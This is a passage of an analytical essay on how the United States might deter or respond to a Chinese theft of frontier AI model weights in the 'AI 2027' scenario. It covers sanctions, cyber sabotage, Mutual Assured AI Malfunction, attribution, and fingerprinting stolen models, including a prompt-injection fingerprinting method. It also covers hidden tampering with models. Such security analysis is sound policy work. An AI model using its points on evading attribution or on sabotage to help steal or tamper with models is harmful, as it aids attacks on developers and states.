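A crackdown on smuggling would hurt China much more. But the United States has strong reasons to stop the smuggling whether or not China steals a model, so Chinese leaders may expect a crackdown anyway. If they do, the threat of one would not deter them from stealing the model.

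Legal penalties are weaker still. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls indictments for AI theft fundamentally reactive because they come after the spy has got in. They also mostly threaten people American police can arrest, which excludes the officials who would order the operation.

Sanctions can last for years, while a stolen model may be useful for only a few months, so accepting detection would appeal mainly to leaders who think those months will decide the AI race.

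Without a declared American policy, Chinese planners would have to guess how the United States would respond. A cautious leadership might fear severe retaliation, but one that badly wanted the weights could persuade itself that little would happen. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible improvements to AI security. They rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. It was not among the ten most cost-effective, a ranking that also considered how hard each measure would be and how much others were already doing.

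### The fortress at Tianwan

In *AI 2027*, the American cyberattacks fail because the Tianwan site, which holds 40 per cent of China's AI computing power, is isolated.

Isolation makes a cyberattack harder but doesn't rule it out. Brundage recalls that Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant despite serious Iranian precautions, in an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. An attack like that takes long preparation, so the scenario's narrow claim that the operations did no serious *immediate* damage is plausible. It would be less plausible if American agencies had already found a way in. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think preparing such disruptions is part of a cyber command's ordinary job.

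The other 60 per cent of China's AI computing power is outside Tianwan. In the scenario, sites without hardened security "rightly fear" American cyberattacks, yet the President seems to leave them alone. Attacking them would punish China without stopping Agent-2, which could keep running at Tianwan.

Concentrating the chips at Tianwan also makes them easier to attack. One successful strike could destroy them all, whereas an attacker would have to find and hit every site if they were spread over 20. The site's location is well known because it is next to the largest nuclear power plant in the world. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Cutting the network cables would not protect the site from a missile. In the story, the White House asks the Pentagon in August 2027 for a plan to attack Chinese data centres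 with conventional force.

The adjacent reactor may protect the site better than its isolation does, since few presidents would risk a radioactive release, or a war with a nuclear power, to punish a theft. But a government that can't sabotage a project quietly must either do nothing or use force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. Tianwan would thus protect China well against a moderate response but poorly against an extreme one. In December 2026 China has no known site of this kind, so even a moderate response could do real damage.

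Military pressure would also constrain the United States. In the story, Taiwan makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips when the two sides move forces around the island. A blockade or war there could deprive the United States of more computing power than any theft would, which gives Washington a strong reason to keep the crisis short.

### Preventing the use of a stolen model

All these costs are punishments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that relies on prevention instead, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if a state seems close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with missiles. Knowing this, states should hesitate to try.

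Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the theory, stress that it requires neither retaliation nor attribution. A rival acts because of what a project is about to do, regardless of who did what in the past. DeepCent could therefore keep denying the theft and still lose its data centre once it was using the stolen model to build a better model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* would draw the main line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs develop their successors without human help. Agent-2 works under human managers, so China could use it for some time before crossing that line.

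Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare it with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is known, and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI progress comes in small steps that a rival may not see, and sabotage may fail or only delay a project until its owner rebuilds. Sabotage could also provoke a much larger conflict. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

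Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison judges a preventive strategy by the standards of a retaliatory one. They also think deterrence can work without exact limits. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows precisely what would follow. The example is weaker than they suggest, because rivals have had little to gain from a blackout in peacetime but would have a great deal to gain from the weights.

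Another objection is more serious for theft. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, note that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat provides little reason to give up. If a thief risks losing only the use of what it stole, it ends up roughly where it began, apart from the loss of some spies. To deter it, the response would have to destroy more than the thief had gained, for example the chips that DeepCent uses for its own models.

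The theory could even be used to justify theft. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, writes that stealing weights is arguably itself a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between states. Chinese leaders who saw American AI research as a bid for dominance could tell themselves that copying a file was restrained self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

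The same comment lists projects that are "harder to surveil or steal weights from" among the developments that could upset the balance. On this point, MAIM conflicts with nearly all writing about protecting weights. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to prevent conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

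### Between detection and accusation

*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden tampering with AI models, says that the risk of attribution constrains states because getting caught attacking American companies harms diplomatic relations and invites retaliation. It still rates states as the most likely to carry out such tampering, so the risk seems to discourage them but not always stop them.

Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and habits of communication, which may make attribution harder. The company may also not disclose the theft. Brundage observes that a company avoids damage to its reputation if the public never learns of a breach.

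The American government has its own reasons not to accuse China publicly. An accusation may reveal how its agencies learned of the theft, and it creates pressure to act. It could also endanger the understanding on AI that Trump announced with Xi in November. Chinese planners could therefore reasonably hope for a private protest. That would spare them embarrassment and perhaps sanctions, but Washington could still respond with covert sabotage, which doesn't require proving its case to anyone.

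### Tracing a stolen model

If a state releases or sells a stolen model, investigators could examine it for a watermark or passphrase, if the developer had planted one. They could also look for a fingerprint, a pattern that training unintentionally leaves in the weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared models by the spread of the numbers in each layer's attention matrices, which help a model relate words to each other. The results suggested that Huawei may have built its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Outsiders could make the comparison because both companies had published their weights.

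Fingerprints can also wrongly suggest that one model was derived from another. One existing method compares the internal activity of two models as they read the same text, and treats a similarity below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the underlying measure on seven models, none derived from another. Even after correction for a statistical bias, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, apparently because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways. In a further test, one small model scored 0.685 against a model it was not derived from, but 0.674 against its own instruction-trained version.

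Tang and colleagues instead track how the activity changes from layer to layer. Their method reliably distinguished related models from unrelated ones, even after further training, merging with other models or storage at lower precision. But it requires access to the inside of the suspect model. If China offered the model only as an online service, investigators would see only its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tries to address this situation. Similar answers would be weak evidence against a company that had distilled the same American model, because distillation also makes a model's answers resemble the original's.

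Most tracing methods also rely on rule-of-thumb thresholds without a statistical guarantee, according to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a method intended to provide one. A match without that guarantee might convince an intelligence agency that already suspected China, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions that allies were expected to join.

None of these methods threatens a state that keeps the model in-house for its own research.

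### Chips, copies and the time left

How much China could do with the stolen weights depends on its chips. In *AI 2027*, China's share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 12 per cent in mid-2026 to 10 per cent in August 2027, and DeepCent uses nearly all of it. OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent, and all American companies together have 70 per cent.

In the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its chips in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 per cent for experiments. The table shows what a thief would need to match those amounts, on the simplifying assumption that its chips are equally good. The last column is for a single Chinese company with a quarter of the country's 12 per cent. The quarter is an invented figure, but a plausible one if China has not merged its AI projects.

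| Use | OpenBrain (20% of world total) | DeepCent (10%) | One Chinese company (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 6% of its chips | 12% | 40% |
| Experiments | 25% | 50% | 167% |
| Left for training and everything else | 69% | 38% | Nothing |

DeepCent could run as many copies as OpenBrain without much trouble. It would struggle to test all the copies' ideas while still training new models. This is consistent with the story, in which DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace. The single company could not match OpenBrain's experiments even with every chip it had. It would still gain from the theft, but far less than a national project would, and the United States might punish the whole country.

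In *AI 2027*, the engineering work needed to use the stolen model takes about a month. An unfamiliar design could lengthen that delay, but it is probably a smaller problem than the model becoming outdated, since Chinese developers already run large models of their own close to the frontier. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. China could then get similar help by renting a model through resellers, as Chinese companies already do. Stealing Agent-2 therefore gives China a head start of about five months, or four after the engineering work.

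### Brundage and Ladish on defence

None of these consequences would matter if the theft failed. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that AI systems can't be protected from capable states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees, at least about weights. Algorithmic secrets fit in a person's head, and he expects most of them to be too expensive to protect. But weights are enormous, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, not even the researchers who use the model every day. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet commerce, which companies routinely protect even though billions of people depend on them.

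He wants to reserve the strictest protection for the most sensitive models. Special hardware and software would let only certain kinds of data through the cables, several people would have to approve any transfer of weights, and guards would protect the building. He admits that the chip features this requires did not yet work for full-sized models when he wrote in early 2025.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, sounds more pessimistic in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He said in February 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights. But he agrees that defence is possible, and called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety because it needs no new fundamental science.

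Brundage and Ladish disagree about who will pay for security. Brundage accepts that competition limits what a company can do alone, and that no company could adopt a measure that halved the speed of its research. He proposes making security cheaper through government research funding, shared designs and published results. Ladish guesses that stopping the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that spent that much would fall behind those that didn't. He is very sceptical that market incentives would be enough, even with a lot of government encouragement, and wants mandatory measures.

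Ladish also wants the government to do more, because its hackers and spies can test defences in ways that private testers legally cannot, and it can screen staff more thoroughly than an employer can. He would prefer fewer AI projects, because each is another target. But he doesn't want officials to run security alone, since foreign hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI too. He also worries about a government monopoly on such a powerful technology.

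Events since then support Ladish's argument about incentives. In 2026 Anthropic still said that no frontier developer could reliably stop the best state attackers, although the weights had become far more valuable. Brundage's case for weights is also somewhat weaker now, because it depends on their size and a thief may be able to compress them. His idea of a vault for a few models remains largely untested, but the draft standards for level 5 now favor a similar approach.

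Brundage measures success by whether stealing a model costs much more than recreating it. That would deter a thief who wanted to save money. But a state in a race wants to save time, and might pay several times the price of training a model to have it five months sooner. Against such a state, the cost of theft matters less than whether the limits on outgoing data hold after the attack is detected.
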